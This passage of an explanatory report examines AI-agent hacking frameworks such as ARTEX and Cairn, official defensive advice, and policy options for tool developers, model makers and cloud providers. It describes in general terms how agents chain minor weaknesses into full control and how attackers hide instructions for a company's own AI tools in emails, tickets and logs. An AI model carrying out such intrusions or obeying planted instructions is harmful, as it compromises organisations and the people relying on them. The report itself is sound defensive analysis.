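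Greig names five of the tools: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. ARTEX works much like Cairn. An operator describes a goal in words, and AI agents turn it into actions. The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill attack many targets at once. Experienced attackers use it too. In late November, Microsoft said it had evidence that prominent state-backed hacking groups in China were using ARTEX. Google has also seen Cairn in intrusions at US aerospace companies.

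Canadian officials have described incidents in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing it. The attack on Perplexity was slow by comparison, and it failed. The Canadian figure isn't an average, however. It comes from attacks that succeeded, and the officials may have singled out the fastest ones.

Greig doesn't say how often each framework appears. Cairn features in many of the published investigations, perhaps because it is especially popular or because its users leave more control panels open. Snorre describes it as apparently one of the most neglected platforms NorForge found, so open control panels may account for some of the attention.

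The overall number of break-ins also seems to have risen. Companies that help hacking victims told Reuters on 30 November that they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches in the previous month than in the same month of 2025, according to Greig. These figures include attacks without AI, so they don't measure how much of the increase comes from agents. Several US government departments also disclosed breaches that autumn, but Greig doesn't attribute all of them to AI.

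According to EconoTimes, a Japan-led investigation counted machines instead and flagged 1,000 servers as suspected infrastructure for AI attacks, while Japan's computer emergency response centre, JPCERT/CC, is tracking 600 to 700. It's difficult to estimate the number of attacks from those figures because attackers' setups differ. The largest group in NorForge's study ran more than 1,100 projects from 14 panels, while the operator in the Perplexity case used at least two machines for three known targets.

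## What does the case show about defending against such attacks?

Official advice on attacks by AI agents consists mostly of precautions companies should already be taking, and what happened at the three companies largely supports it. It's less clear whether a company can apply those precautions everywhere an agent might look, or whether people can react fast enough when a precaution fails.

### The official advice

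According to CISA, attackers with agentic offensive frameworks exploit familiar weaknesses, but faster and more widely. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) therefore urges companies to put fewer systems on the internet, install security updates promptly, and give every account and program only the permissions it needs. It also recommends login methods that resist phishing, such as a physical security key that won't work on a fake website. It advises companies to divide their networks so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest, keep logs on a separate, protected system, and rehearse their response to an attack.

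Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly believes best practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. The agency considers current attacks noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also expects such attacks to become harder to detect, and it puts more emphasis on their speed. Its *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) says companies should practise for incidents that unfold "within hours rather than days". It also recommends that they keep protected backups and review what access outside applications have to their systems, which CISA's alert doesn't mention.

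The most detailed advice is in the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice of 5 December. (Both US agencies write "super intelligence" where the others write "AI".) The FBI tells companies to replace permanent machine credentials with short-lived tokens for specific tasks. It also advises them to first fix the weaknesses that lead to critical systems, rather than fix weaknesses in order of severity, because agents quickly combine minor mistakes. For example, a test page might reveal the name of an internal account, that account might have access to a settings folder, and the folder might contain an administrator's key that gives an intruder full control.

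### Would it have helped the three targets?

This table applies the main measures to what the press reported about each company. The entries are inferences, since nobody has published a full investigation of Company A or Company B.

| Measure | Perplexity | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer systems on the internet | Limited use, since the product has to fetch links | No clear effect | Would have closed the reported way in |
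| Minimal permissions | Kept the agent's accounts from reaching anything private | Could have limited what the token allowed | Could have limited what the stolen keys allowed |
| Short-lived credentials | Not tested, as the agent got none | The old token would probably have expired | The stolen keys would have expired sooner |
| Phishing-resistant login | No effect, since the agent signed up for its own accounts | No effect on a token that already worked | Only useful if the interface required a login |
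| Prompt security updates | No missing update reported | No missing update reported | No missing update reported |

Prompt software updates and stronger logins are standard defenses, but neither would clearly have stopped the reported break-ins. At Company A, the agent already had a working token, so it would not have faced a second login step. Both measures still help against the many other attackers who guess passwords or exploit known flaws.

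CISA mentions leaked secrets only as one type of incident to rehearse. The FBI's advice on short-lived tokens fits Company A's case better, and so does the simpler rule of cancelling any credential that has ever been in a code repository. Company A couldn't have applied that rule on its own, because the token belonged to a customer. But it could have made all its customers' tokens expire after, say, 30 days without use.

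### How much can three cases support?

Perplexity's ordinary controls reportedly worked, while the other two companies had left attackers a way in. This fits the official view, but it's weak evidence for a general rule, partly because the account comes from Perplexity itself.

After almost any break-in, investigators can find a precaution that the victim neglected. Large organisations, including those that nobody has broken into, always have some old account or forgotten server. So investigators would keep finding that victims had neglected the basics even if the basics made little difference.

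A fairer test of ordinary controls would grade companies before anyone attacked them. If auditors scored 200 companies and agents later broke into 4 of the 100 best and 30 of the 100 worst, that would be strong evidence for the controls, while 15 and 18 would be weak evidence. The Perplexity case involves only three companies, which no one graded in advance and which we know about only because one operator left a server open.

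The national agencies have seen many more incidents, which makes their agreement more persuasive than this one case, although they too learn about most incidents afterwards. At least one incident is a clear exception. At the East Asian university, agents found a previously unreported flaw in a medical imaging application. Prompt updating could not have helped because no update existed, but dividing the network or taking the application off the internet might have.

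If Perplexity's account is right, a company can withstand two weeks of attempted attacks by an AI agent without unusual defences, but we can't tell from this case how often companies with similar controls will do so.

### Defensive minimalism

Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that companies need "defensive minimalism" as well as protection for what they have. This means reducing what attackers can reach to the smallest set of capabilities people need for their jobs (Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*).

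He argues that skilled human attackers were scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else mostly faced uniform automated scans. A small firm's unusual, home-made software was fairly safe because learning how it worked wasn't worth an expert's time. Agents can examine custom applications, old APIs, forgotten web addresses and the history of code repositories without taking up much of that time.

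The July intrusion at Hugging Face shows the scale of this attention. Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, notes that investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds. In Lorica's view, most of the weaknesses that attackers exploited in recent incidents were ordinary, but an attacker could now fail thousands of times and keep trying.

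Removing systems from the internet can greatly reduce an agent's chance of finding a serious mistake. If a company has 300 systems online, each with an independent 1% chance of containing such a mistake, an agent that examines them all thoroughly has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the company removes 250 of the systems and changes nothing else, that chance falls to about 39%.

The company could get a similar benefit by keeping all 300 systems and cutting the rate of mistakes from 1% to 0.17%, which would make the agent's chance about 40%. But staff would have to be about six times as reliable, even on systems that nobody remembers. Switching off a forgotten system is often easier than maintaining it well.

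Company B is a good example for Roth because a company could take a demonstration environment off the internet without customers noticing. Perplexity is a harder case because it can't drop link-fetching and has to protect it instead.

Removing things is also hard because somebody usually depends on them. Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, gives the example of an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because its software depends on something older than the iPhone. A defender may need several people's agreement to change one machine, while an attacker doesn't need a committee's approval. David Chismon makes a related point in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, citing security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political.

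The NCSC's view has moved closer to Roth's. On 24 November it stressed that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses. A week later it described "a significant step up in cyber capability", after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the test contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC now advises companies to expose less to the internet and install updates within hours.

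These two positions are compatible. Agents may mostly use old weaknesses today because there are so many, and may turn to new ones as companies fix the old ones. A system that agents can't reach is safe from direct attack in either case.

### Who should pull the plug?

Roth's argument is also about speed, since an alert may arrive within seconds but the decision to take a working system offline can take an hour. The largest sweep in the Perplexity case lasted 13 minutes, so a decision made an hour after the first request would have come 47 minutes after the sweep ended. The sweep apparently did no harm, because the company's controls refused the requests automatically.

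The best-documented of the operator's campaigns, probably the one against Company A, lasted at least 19.5 hours. A prepared team could have intervened in that time if someone had noticed the agent. The case therefore supports investing in monitoring and rehearsal more than in reactions within seconds. Faster attacks, such as those that gained privileged cloud access in under three hours, leave less time to coordinate a response.

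CISA wants companies to name people who can carry out containment actions the companies have already approved and tested. The FBI goes further and says software should automatically revoke compromised credentials and isolate affected systems, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards.

CISA's approach lets organizations argue about costs before an attack, but someone still has to be on duty to respond when one happens. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) quotes several people from security companies on this problem. Harry Thomas of Frenos describes an employee at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what to disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens says a rural hospital may have nobody watching alerts overnight, and he wants the government to help fund shared monitoring. The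 staffing problem is real, though both work for vendors that could benefit from such spending.

Automatic containment solves the staffing problem, but it also acts on false alarms. For example, suppose a service has 100,000 genuine customers and 40 accounts that belong to an attacker. A rule that catches 95% of the attacker's accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the customers would suspend 38 hostile accounts and 100 innocent ones. Nearly three quarters of the suspended accounts would belong to genuine customers.

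Whether it is acceptable for an automated defence to disrupt legitimate users depends on how much it harms them. Confirming an email address takes a customer a minute, but a hospital that loses access to patient records could face an emergency. It makes sense to automate actions that are easy to reverse, such as cancelling a single token when the program can immediately get a new one, and to leave a full shutdown to a person.

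Attackers can also exploit automatic responses. If a company blocks any network address that sends suspicious requests, an attacker can send such requests through an address that customers share, which gets those customers blocked too.

Letting an AI agent make the decision adds another risk. The FBI warns that attackers can hide instructions for a company's own AI tools in material such as emails and customer tickets, and says any system that reads such material must be unable to change records or settings without human approval. Server logs can also contain text that an attacker wrote, so an AI tool that reads them and can block accounts would be exposed to the same trick. A company could follow both pieces of FBI advice by using fixed rules for urgent containment and having people approve anything an AI tool proposes. Perplexity's agent platform reportedly drafted changes and engineers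 deployed them, which fits the FBI's advice on human approval.

Chismon has also warned that autonomous AI defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on, as Martin reports. The NCSC does want them eventually, and Futurescot describes the agency's plan for "red" agents that look for weaknesses in a system and "blue" agents that detect and contain break-ins at machine speed.

Canada's government has already had to accept some disruption to defend its networks. On 30 November it said it might take public websites and services offline as a precaution after intruders, apparently using AI tools, got in. Cornelißen reports that the portal for import and export permits was among the affected services and was unavailable until 28 November. This disrupted businesses that needed a permit.

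### Should developers publish these tools?

The FBI recommends that companies test their own networks automatically to find weaknesses before an attacker does. Frameworks like Cairn can run these tests. A small company that can't afford a team of penetration testers could use such a framework and pay only for the language model. If the framework's code is published, outside researchers can also inspect it to learn how to detect the framework.

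Attackers get the same tool, and they may benefit sooner. They can exploit a weakness as soon as they find it, while defenders have to work out who owns the system, repair it and check that nothing else breaks. A tool that finds weaknesses equally well for both sides can therefore help attackers more, at least until defenders catch up with repairs.

ARTEX, a framework similar to Cairn, shows how hard it is to reverse a release. Its developer published it in the summer of 2026. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) reports in *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* that the developer made the project closed source on 8 October, after people had copied it more than 12,000 times. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the developer acknowledged the misuse but denied responsibility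 for crimes committed with the tool. The FBI found that ARTEX remained available through copies, modified versions and a commercial edition.

Use of ARTEX seems to have grown after the withdrawal. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596, or 90%, first appeared after 8 October. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers. News coverage may also have attracted new users, and there might have been more without the withdrawal, so the count doesn't show that it had no effect.

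The ARTEX episode is therefore good evidence against relying on withdrawal, but weak evidence of what would have happened if the developer had never published the code. Supporters of publication can argue that attackers would have used another tool, and alternatives do exist. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security attributes about 46% of the AI-enabled attack infrastructure it found worldwide to ARTEX, 28% to CyberStrikeAI and 14% to PentAGI. Critics can reply that developers also chose to publish those alternatives, and that each one saves attackers the work of building their own.

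One option between full publication and secrecy is for a developer to offer the tool as an online service that tests a website only after the customer proves control of it, for instance by placing a code on the site. If the source code were downloadable, an attacker could delete this check. An online service would be harder for outsiders to inspect, and the developer would have to pay to run it, but these drawbacks seem reasonable for a tool that can attack many organisations at once. The argument for open publication is stronger for tools that detect weaknesses without exploiting them.

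### What model makers could do

A framework is of little use without a language model, but the models in Unit 42's cases did not refuse the work. Refusals are also limited because a hired tester and a thief may ask for the same thing, and the model usually can't check who has permission. Refusing both would deprive defenders of a useful tool, but accepting any claim of permission would help thieves.

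A company that runs its model as an online service can look for patterns across an account's requests. One request to test a login page is ordinary, but the company should ask for an explanation if an account probes 19 unrelated organisations in two months. The customer might be a security testing firm with 19 clients, but then it should be able to show contracts. Anthropic's discovery of the 2025 espionage campaign shows that a provider can detect this kind of misuse on its own service.

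Developers who release models for download can't do any of this afterwards, because anyone who has the files can run them privately and may be able to remove safeguards. The developers' main opportunity is before release, when they can test how much a model helps with attacks and decide whether to publish it.

Martin quotes the NCSC as blaming the low cost of these attacks partly on "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers are relevant to the Perplexity case because an attacker banned by a provider can use them to buy access through someone else's stolen account and appear to be a trusted customer. Keeping model credentials safe therefore protects others besides the account holder.

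### What cloud providers could do

Cloud providers already offer logs, spending alerts and rules about which models an account may use, but customers often have to switch them on. Providers could turn some of these on by default. The coverage doesn't show which limits applied to the accounts in this case. The following figures are invented.

The small firm whose key was stolen usually spent $50 a day, but the thief ran up charges of $10,000 a day. If the provider had paused any account that reached ten times its usual daily spending, it would have stopped the thief after about 70 minutes, and the bill would have been roughly $500 instead of $30,000.

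The same rule would do little for a company that normally spends $50,000 a day, because a thief could add $450,000 before reaching the limit. Large customers need narrower checks, such as a separate limit for each key or an alert when a key starts running a model it has never used. A provider could also require the account's owner to approve each newly activated model from a separate device. That would hinder thieves who switch on AI services in accounts that have never used them, but not thieves who steal a key that already has access to the models they want.

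A pause would also take the small firm's own support assistant offline, and could do the same to a firm whose product had become popular overnight. Providers could let customers raise the limit in advance, or slow requests down while they try to reach the owner. However, they may have little financial reason to accept complaints about pauses as long as they can charge customers for stolen use. If providers had to bear part of that cost, they would have a stronger incentive to notice sudden changes in how a key is used.
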